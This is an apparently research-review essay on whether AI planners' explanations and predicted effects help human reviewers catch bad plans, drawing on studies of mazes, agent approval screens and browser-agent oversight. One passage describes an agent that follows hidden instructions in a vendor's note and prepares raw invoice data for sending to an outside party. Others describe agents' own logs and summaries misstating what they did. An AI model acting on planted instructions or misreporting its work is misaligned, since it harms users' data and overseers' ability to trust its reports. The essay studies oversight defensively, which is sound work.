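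The bigger difficulty is that explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze. Participants could see every wall, and every mistake by the AI appeared in its explanation as an illegal step through one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't produce such perfect explanations, and that results may differ for high-stakes or open-ended tasks. The explanation of Washington's change of disinfectant contained no such visible error.

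### Explanations that let the reader verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. The paper's test is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

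Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons and judged that the explanations in 24 of them didn't allow verification. In 21 of those, the person and AI together did not outperform whichever of them did better alone. In the other three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so without explanations, using only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In the five comparisons where the explanations did allow verification, including the maze experiments, the team always outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see each study's result when they classified it, and "allows verification" leaves some room for judgment.

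A planner's explanation resembles a certificate in computer science, which lets someone check an answer without having to find it. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each border once. The check is one-sided, though, because a colouring with a mistake doesn't prove that no correct one exists. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a mistake in a planner's argument has lost a reason to accept the plan but hasn't shown that the plan is bad.

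Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which exit has the shortest route. A route to the recommended exit proves only that someone can reach it. They conjecture that readers would need to see the shortest routes to all three exits for the explanation to help. Similarly, when a planner claims to have found the best plan, explaining why that plan works gives the reviewer nothing to compare it with.

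Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without verifying anything, by directing people to information they already have. For example, a warning that an AI is often wrong about a certain kind of case can't verify any single answer, but it can help the reader decide when to rely on other knowledge. Their reanalysis of the hotel reviews supports this, since accuracy rose even though highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake. Fok and Weld count the same study as a failure because the AI alone outperformed the people it was helping. Both readings can be right. A hint about where to look is useful to a reviewer who has to catch bad plans, even if it can't establish whether a plan is bad.

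Newer experiments support the practical side of the verifiability claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third received an explanation written by a language model. Both the paragraphs and the explanations made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more of the errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this problem was worse for more complex answers.

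The comparison put the explanations at some disadvantage, because the researchers prompted the model to justify whatever answer it received, right or wrong. In some cases the model instead explained why the answer was incorrect. The result is still relevant here, because a planner defending its own plan would be doing much the same thing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the response came with sources. Even compared with having no explanation, they also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

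Better AI systems may not make this easier. Zhu and colleagues scored explanations by how often they led raters to the right verdict, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers and to cases the raters had found easy or hard without an explanation. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to get the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of those models' mistakes. Training can have the same effect. Before a small model, Tulu 3.1, was trained towards preferred responses, raters caught 72% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they would have accepted without an explanation. After that training, they caught 60%. Some of the difference between models may arise because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors would be difficult to spot whatever the explanation.

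Adding information from outside the explanations helped, such as disagreements with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact-check. Rewriting the explanations in a different style didn't help. For plan review, this suggests asking the planner for material that the reviewer can compare with something else, since a clearer version of the same argument may be more convincing without helping the reviewer judge the plan.

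### What a reviewer can check, and when

Claims in an explanation can take anywhere from a minute to years to confirm. The table sorts claims that an explanation of Washington's switch might have contained.

| When a check is possible | Example | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A 47% fall would bring by-products from 84 ppb to about 45, below the new limit of 80. Other cities have made the same switch safely. | Look up the measurements, redo the sum, and ask the other cities' utilities. | Facts that the explanation leaves out, and differences between the cities' pipes or water |
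| By simulation or trial | Lead will stay low in houses with lead pipes. | Model the chemistry, or run the new water through old lead pipes for some months. | Anything the simulation lacks, and anything that no one measures in the trial |
| Only after execution | Nitrification will be rare over the next five years. | Monitor the whole system. | Harm that occurs before anyone has the results |

Reviewers can check some claims immediately, such as facts, precedents and arithmetic. A planner can make these much quicker to check by giving the document and page for each fact and writing out each calculation. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, notes that an author does the work of structuring an argument once, while every later reader has to work to reconstruct it. If six people review a plan, a planner who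 saves each of them ten minutes saves an hour in total.

Unlike reading, a trial can expose a mechanism nobody has thought of. A pipe-loop study using old lead pipes from Washington houses would probably have revealed the rise in lead, even if nobody knew about the crust inside the pipes. A simulation would have shown it only if its equations included the crust. So for a plan in a poorly understood system, a small physical trial may be more useful than an elaborate model, particularly one that the planner built from the same knowledge as the plan.

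When only time can test a claim, even the result may be hard to interpret. Fok and Weld point out that the outcomes of many real decisions depend partly on chance. If a planner gives nitrification a 5% chance and it happens, the estimate may still have been sound. But the reviewer can often test part of such a claim with a trial. The utility could switch one district first, with an agreed lead level at which it would go back to chlorine.

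A reviewer who looks up three facts and finds them correct may trust the rest of the explanation too much. A correct calculation about by-products isn't evidence that the claim about lead is right, and the plan may depend on claims that are harder to confirm than the ones the reviewer checked.

### Comparing minutes of checking with the loss avoided

Checks usually get more expensive as they go deeper. A reader can catch an obvious slip quickly, while subtler errors may require a fresh calculation or an outside expert. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a formula for the cost of using an AI and then checking its work:

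cost = a + c + (1 − p) × f × w,

where a is the cost of using the AI, c the cost of the check, p the chance that the AI's work is correct, f the chance that the check catches an error, and w the cost of redoing the work. The formula counts only work. For a plan, there is also the loss L from an error that slips through, which adds (1 − p) × (1 − f) × L. Without a check, the expected cost is a + (1 − p) × L. Comparing the two, a check pays for itself when

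(1 − p) × f × (L − w) > c.

Suppose a planner proposes a new production line for a factory and claims that the building's power supply can carry it. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the claim has a 5% chance of being false. Discovering the error after installation would mean 200 hours (12,000 minutes) of work, while correcting the plan on paper would take 600 minutes. Catching the error before installation therefore saves 11,400 minutes. The reviewer can check the claim in three ways.

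| Check | Minutes spent | Chance of catching the error | Expected minutes saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the explanation and see whether it sounds right | 5 | 5% | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Compare the planner's list of electrical loads with the machines' manuals and add them up | 30 | 60% | 342 | 312 |
| Survey the building and calculate everything afresh | 480 | 90% | 513 | 33 |

Most of the explanation's value comes from the list of loads, which makes the 30-minute check possible. Without the list, the reviewer could only do a quick read or a full day's survey, and neither gains much. The check still misses 40% of errors, for example when the planner leaves a machine off the list.

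If the loads add up correctly, the chance of an error falls to about 2%. A survey that would catch 90% of the remaining errors would then save an expected 212 minutes but take 480, so the reviewer should stop checking. If a mistake would waste 2,000 hours instead of 200, the same survey would save about 2,200 minutes and be well worth doing.

All of this assumes that the reviewer also bears the loss. A reviewer who bears only 1% of it would spend 30 minutes checking the list of loads to save an expected 3.4 minutes, and would personally do better to approve the plan unread. Quicker checks would narrow that gap but wouldn't close it. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests also rewarding reviewers for correct verdicts, or at least giving them paid time to reach them.

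## Experiments in which people judged plans and their stated effects

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge an answer, such as an exit from a maze or the solution to a maths problem. The few studies that have tested how well people judge plans differ in who wrote the statement of effects and what the researchers compared it with. In some, people gave their verdict only after the work was finished.

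### Judging plans from their steps alone

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides a baseline for how well people judge plans that come with no stated effects. In the experiment, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, which ran on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan for each task. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result, and the assistant then carried it out one step at a time. About half of the participants could edit the plans beforehand, and about half of each group could correct the assistant's actions along the way.

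The researchers rated three of the six plans as flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this limit to the participants.

He and colleagues called a person's trust calibrated if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, about half of the answers met this standard, which is what chance would produce. The results for individual tasks show why. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted each flawless plan and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. The average was about 87% for both kinds, so these reviewers barely distinguished between them.

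The ratings leave some doubt about how poorly people judged the plans, because they describe how complete a plan was, not its outcome. The flawed credit-card plan still produced the right result in 78% of the runs in which nobody could intervene. The flawless plan for Japan did so in only 6%, because the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Some people who trusted a "flawed" plan had therefore predicted its outcome correctly. But the reviewers don't do much better when their answers are scored by outcome. In the same group, 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and 81% trusted the plan for Japan.

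He and colleagues had expected editing a plan to make people more critical of it, as debugging does. Editing did not improve calibration on any task, and worsened it for a plan to set alarms. A few participants repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On average, though, editing lowered the quality of all three flawless plans. It also left people more frustrated and less confident. The researchers suspect the plans were too plausible, since all of them had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

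None of these plans included predicted results, so the study can't show whether predictions would have helped. An accurate prediction that the currency plan would leave one transaction in the account instead of two would have exposed the flaw to almost anyone. But the model that wrote the plan evidently missed the flaw, and if asked for the expected effects, it would probably have predicted that both transactions would go through.

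### Stating the combined consequence of an action

In the most direct test of a stated consequence, people reviewed single actions that an AI agent was about to take partway through a longer job. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is that the file contains the raw rows, which the agent put there several steps earlier.

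In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action pending. Above the buttons, a short statement explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. Links lead to the recorded events behind each claim. The screen gives no verdict, so the reviewer still has to notice that the transfer conflicts with the restriction.

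The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about whether to approve an action before it ran, and half of the decisions were about harmful actions. The third-to-last column in the table shows the gap between the two approval rates, which is the simple measure of discrimination used earlier.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Gap | Comprehension | Median time |
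|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as in the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

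Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contain the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organising those facts around a consequence. With the consequence stated, people approved 29 of 120 harmful actions instead of 39, and 103 of 120 legitimate ones instead of 105. They became slightly stricter overall, although studies of explanations have raised fears of leniency. They also decided about five seconds faster, and their confidence matched their accuracy a little better.

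The difference in harmful approvals could still be due to chance. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The interval for comprehension also includes zero. The researchers call their results exploratory because each screen had only 20 participants and they had not registered the analysis in advance. They add that professional reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may behave differently from volunteers who see one every other time.

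The new screen's benefit also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose again that approving a harmful action carries a penalty of 5 and refusing a legitimate one carries a penalty of 1. In the experiment, the total penalty is then 5 × 39 + 15 = 210 with the log and 5 × 29 + 17 = 162 with the consequence screen. If only 50 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people approved them at the same rates, the totals would be 200 and 195, because the extra refusals of legitimate requests would offset most of the gain. People might also stop reading the screen if it almost never showed anything wrong, which Hossain and colleagues regard as the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

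The statement didn't help with every kind of harm. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either screen. The researchers suggest that a single sentence may compress the chain too much, and that reviewers may need to see it step by step. This matters for longer plans, in which an effect may pass through several steps before it does damage.

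There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying this result to an AI planner. The agent did not write the statements; a separate monitor produced them by recording the agent's actual operations and tracing which files came from which data. The statements were also always correct in the experiment with people. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, but when part of the record was missing it caught only 51 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. The researchers warn that a confident but mistaken summary could lead people to trust the system too much, and they recommend a study in which some summaries are wrong.

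The second reason is that the stated consequence was already in the record, since a careful reader of the log could work out that the file contained raw rows. The reviewers in Washington needed a forecast of how chloramine would act on old lead pipes, which no log of past events contained. Where the record is enough, a program may be able to act without a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block suspicious actions by itself, one agent's harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the legitimate jobs it completed fell only from 104 to 100.

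### Projected impacts that the reviewer can recompute

A series of Australian experiments comes closer to plan review, because the statements are forecasts, some of which are wrong. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They consider how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others would detect it and how much fuel it would use, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. Thunderstorms and other hazards on a vehicle's route change its figures. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B. The participant then accepts Plan A or switches to Plan B.

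In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each judge 200 such recommendations. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. On half of the missions, its display showed only the weight given to each quality. On the other half, it also showed how the scores were calculated and the predicted effects of the hazards on each plan. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the Recommender more. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a later paper from the same line of research, gives the effect on accuracy in earlier studies as 0.43 standard deviations, which it classes as small to medium.

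For a reviewer whose main job is to stop bad plans, it matters whether that gain comes from accepting more correct advice or rejecting more wrong advice. In two earlier experiments by the same group, the fuller display helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, but mainly because they accepted more of the correct advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general. Tatasciore and colleagues mention a study by Bhaskara's team in which more information made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at distinguishing it from correct advice. By contrast, a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment in which people got better both at accepting correct proposals and at rejecting incorrect ones, and a similar experiment that found the same.

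A planner's track record may explain some of this variation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. Both versions of the display showed its final score for each vehicle on each quality. The fuller version also showed which hazards it had taken into account and how much each had changed the score. The added detail again made decisions faster and more accurate. With the less reliable Recommender, it also stopped people from rejecting good advice. But it did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice from the more reliable one.

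Gegoff and colleagues think people save effort by checking a source less when it has usually been right, as participants in the maze experiments saved effort by accepting the AI's answer. This is a problem for reviewing capable planners. If 90% of a planner's proposals are good, the reviewer is needed mostly for the other 10%, and in this experiment the extra information did not help with those.

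The conditions for catching an error were otherwise favourable. The Recommender made mistakes by ignoring a hazard or miscalculating its effect, and the map showed every hazard and its true effect. A participant with the fuller display could see a thunderstorm on the route and notice that it was missing from the calculation. Participants also learned after each mission whether they had been right, so they could improve with practice. No map would have shown a hazard that nobody knew about, like the one in Washington.

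### An explanation that contained the verdict

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides less evidence on the question than any of these experiments, although its title fits the question best. Thirty people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from a language model without explanations and two from the same model with explanations. Each pair had one correct plan and one incorrect plan. People judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.020).

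The procedure explains the result, because participants could judge both explained plans correctly by repeating what they had read. Before giving their verdict on each of these plans, they read an explanation that truthfully stated whether the plan was right. For example, they read that a plan was wrong because the robot failed to move ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. They judged the plans without explanations before learning whether those plans were right.

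The improvement was about seven more correct verdicts across all participants. More surprisingly, they still got about 12% of their verdicts wrong after reading the answer. Perhaps some weren't paying attention, or didn't believe an explanation they thought came from the planner. Either way, a correct and explicit explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, even when people earn a bonus for accuracy.

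An ordinary planner would not produce explanations like these, which the researchers wrote by hand after checking the plans. A planner that could detect that ball 4 never reaches room 1 could also repair the plan, and would be unlikely to submit it unrepaired. A reviewer who receives a bad plan is likely to receive with it an explanation that all the balls will arrive. To find out how people respond to that, the researchers would have had to attach sincere but mistaken explanations to the incorrect plans.

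In another condition of the same experiment, participants could choose one of two steps and have the model rewrite the plan from there, though the new version wasn't guaranteed to be better. They judged an average of 1.38 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 for the plain plans, and their trust in the planner rose slightly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and examine it less closely. This would fit the study by He and colleagues, in which editing plans didn't make people more critical. Explanations had no clear effect on trust.

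### Checking a finished run

In many studies of AI agents, people check the work after the agent has done it. They have the final answer, a log of the agent's actions and often screenshots. A reviewer who judges a plan beforehand has none of this and must predict the result. The two tasks therefore expose different errors. Someone checking the trip to Japan after it was booked could see that the assistant had booked the wrong itinerary, but the plan gave no sign of this. However, checking afterwards is too late if the action can't be undone.

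Studies of finished runs also show what makes people believe an AI system's account of its own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The research team was mostly at Microsoft Research, and each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists everything the agent does. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake was to estimate the price of a child's ticket after failing to find it. It did this six times, and participants noticed three times.

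The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. The researchers used different tasks for each summary, so the tasks may account for part of the difference.

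The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable; one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Judging by the process is a weak test even for finished work, because an agent can take sensible steps and carry one out badly. It is a larger problem when people review plans, because a plan without stated effects describes little besides the process.

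In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the agent's full log. Green ticks marked the requirements the agent had met, and clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant part of the log. Each of the 12 participants judged four runs with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

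| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display helped people reject wrong answers faster, but accuracy rose by only two correct verdicts, from 35 to 37 out of 48. The averages reported for each type of verdict imply that both extra correct verdicts were acceptances of right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the false acceptance rate stayed at 46%, but they became more confident in their false acceptances with the new one. With so few participants, even the increase in confidence is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

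The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers based the display on the agent's own log, so if the log falsely indicated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. This partly matches the study that Hossain and colleagues recommended, because reviewers saw a clear, well-organised summary that repeated the system's mistakes. A planner that misjudges its plan's effects would give its reviewer something similar. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere.

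The comparison may understate the display's effect in everyday use. Participants had a browser and several minutes for each task, so many redid the task themselves, whichever display they saw. A busier reviewer might rely more on the summary, so a good summary could help more, but a wrong one would also do more harm.

The specification's list of assumptions looks useful for plans. Participants liked it, and two used it to find errors in the second study. The aquarium's price, for example, depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, which the user hadn't mentioned. A planner could state such an assumption beforehand, and the reviewer would often know at once whether it was true. But the agent made many of its assumptions only when it encountered something unexpected, such as a missing price, so a list written before the run could not have included them.

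### Simulating the outcomes before approval

A system could simulate a plan's outcomes for reviewers who find them hard to predict, as *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes for AI agents. In the paper's example, an agent planning a trip proposes booking a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. A conventional system would ask the user to approve the booking. The proposed system would also show a 30% risk that the short connection causes a delay, and the user could compare this flight with a later one that costs $50 more and carries no such risk. Another simulated option might go to a different airport that the user hadn't considered.

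He and Lim did not test the idea with users, so their paper adds no evidence that people would choose better. They warn that a language model that simulates its own future actions may invent results, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic. They also note that errors accumulate as the simulation extends further ahead, and that showing more alternatives gives the user more to compare. A simulation that the planner runs would also share any gaps in the planner's world model.

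The idea has a precedent in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A method published by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, lets such a program answer a question like "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right until you hit a wall and then up?" The program's policy, written π_t, is the rule by which it picks an action in every situation. To answer, it first builds a second policy, π_f, that behaves roughly as the user suggested. It does this by adding a bonus to the value it has learned for each action:

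Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Here Q_t(s, a) is the long-run reward the program expects from taking action a in situation s, and Q_I(s, a) is the bonus for the actions in the user's question. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current situation, so the program gradually returns to its usual behaviour.

Next, the program runs both policies through a model that predicts how each action changes the situation. It translates the results into terms a person would use, such as reaching the goal, entering the forest or standing next to a monster. This gives a list of expected consequences for each policy, Path(π_t) and Path(π_f). The simplest explanation lists everything in Path(π_t) that isn't in Path(π_f). It leaves out consequences that only the user's alternative would have, such as a benefit the program gives up by taking its own route. A plan reviewer would probably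 want the fuller version, which gives the differences in both directions.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more to understand the program's behaviour. People preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and detailed explanations to brief ones. The study did not test whether the explanations improved people's understanding or helped them recognise a bad strategy. The task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may be why explanations of single actions seemed pointless.

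A later experiment did measure performance, but on a different task. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave people a diagram of the rules that a program followed in a maze and asked them to predict its next move. A complete explanation contained all the rules. A contrastive one contained only the cases in which the program differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised, with a note that it otherwise followed that policy. When the complete explanation was no longer than the contrastive one, people generally either answered faster or found the question easier with it. When it was longer, they did no worse with it. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can manage this kind of task.

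People in this experiment predicted a program's next move rather than judging whether its plan was good, and the diagrams they saw described actions without their effects. Still, the experiment suggests that a contrast makes more work for the reader, who has to keep the alternative in mind. A reviewer who already knows the current arrangements well, such as an engineer who has run the existing water system for years, might find a short list of differences easy to use, but someone new to the system would probably need the full account.

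### The comparison that is still missing

Together, these studies suggest that stated effects can improve reviewers' verdicts when the statements are correct, or when reviewers can find the errors in them from other information on the same screen. The improvement is modest, and some of it comes from reviewers accepting more good advice. There is much less reason to think that stated effects help people catch the occasional bad plan from a planner that is usually right, or an error the planner has repeated in its summary.

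None of the studies compared how people judged the same plans before execution with and without the planner's predictions, when those predictions could be wrong and the reviewers didn't know enough to recompute them. The study by Tatasciore and colleagues came closest, but its fuller display added the Recommender's calculations along with the projected impacts, so the effect of the predictions alone is unknown. Its participants also had all the data they needed to check both.

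An experiment that filled this gap would need two kinds of bad plan. In the first, the planner would predict the harmful effect and report it without recognising that the reviewer would object, as if the Washington explanation had mentioned in passing that lead would rise. In the second, the planner would not foresee the harm and would predict a good outcome. Stated effects should help reviewers reject plans of the first kind but might make them more willing to accept the second, so an average over both could hide both effects. Some reviewers should also receive a text of the same length that restates the steps without predictions, because reviewers might change their verdicts simply because they were given an explanation.

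The experiment would also have to be larger than most of these. Suppose stated effects reduce false acceptances by as much as the consequence screen appeared to, from 32.5% to 24.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 460 verdicts on bad plans in each condition, even if every verdict were independent. Hossain and colleagues had 120 for each screen, from 20 people.

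## How causal reasons change what people accept

A planner can also state what should cause the effects it predicts. These causal reasons are probably the hardest part of an explanation for a weaker reviewer to judge, because judging them takes knowledge of the subject. They can also be the most convincing part. Psychologists have found that people may think a forecast more likely when it includes a cause, even though an event and a particular cause are less likely to occur together than the event is to occur at all.

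### How a story raises belief without evidence

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

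These estimates can't both be right. Write I for the invasion and S for the suspension. Every possible future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so

P(I and S) = P(I) × P(S given I) ≤ P(S).

If the combination has a 0.47% chance, the suspension alone must be at least that likely. Evidently, few forecasters had thought of the invasion as a reason for a break in relations until prompted. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result with natural disasters. People gave a 2.2% chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

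Each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. The experiment measured how much an estimate depends on the causes that happen to come to mind. A plan reviewer is in a similar position, because they usually see one version of the plan and one explanation of why it will work.

The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics have argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make some of these answers less foolish than they look. But it is still a mistake for a reviewer to approve a plan because it sounds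 plausible, and an explanation could encourage that mistake.

A cause can also be a good reason to believe a forecast. Suppose a planner predicts that lead will stay low because added lime will raise the water's pH and slow the corrosion of the pipes. A reviewer who didn't know what lime does should now think low lead more likely. The whole story (the lime raises the pH, corrosion slows and lead stays low) still can't be more likely than low lead by itself, since lead might stay low for some other reason. But an invented mechanism can make the forecast feel as natural as a true one does.

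Long plans raise a related problem. Suppose a schedule for a factory depends on five things: the permit arrives, the ground can bear the building, the supplier delivers the machines, the power connection is ready, and the operators finish their training. Each has a 90% chance of going well. If they are independent, the chance that all five go well is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

A reviewer who reads five convincing paragraphs, each about a step with a 90% chance of success, may come away about 90% sure of the plan, when the right figure is 59%. That figure assumes the steps fail independently. If a single problem, such as a shortage of money, would cause all five failures at once, the plan's chance of success is 90%. If no two steps could fail together, it is 50%.

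People seem to make this mistake. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven-draw bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the single-draw bet had a 50% chance.

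Listing the steps can mislead a reviewer who judges how well each step follows from the last without considering how likely all five are to happen. The list doesn't make the plan riskier, because the factory needed all five steps whether or not the planner wrote them down. It could even help a reviewer who multiplied the steps' chances together.

Explaining an event can make people think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave people case histories of real patients and asked them to explain some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. The participants then learned that nobody knew whether the event had happened. They still rated it as more likely than did people who hadn't explained it. So did participants who had known from the start that the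 event was only a possibility.

Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He proposed that people who explain an outcome provisionally treat it as true, which affects how they interpret the evidence and what other information they look for. Explaining the opposite outcome tends to weaken the effect. In most of these studies people produced the explanation themselves, whereas a plan reviewer reads one that a planner wrote. Reading an explanation may have a weaker effect than writing one, but a reader who follows an argument closely still has to imagine its conclusion coming true.

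In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote that persuasion is one goal of explanation, but that it should come only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. The psychological experiments suggest that people may be persuaded without such understanding. More recent studies have tested this with explanations that language models wrote.

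### Explaining right and wrong answers to exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the study whose participants most closely match weak reviewers. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

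Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right. Four were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict on top of a fee of three dollars. The language model DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and participants saw them in one of five forms, with 25 people assigned to each:

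- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the long text that the model generates before it answers
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

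The results below include the false acceptance rate, which Palod and colleagues call misjudgment.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
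| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

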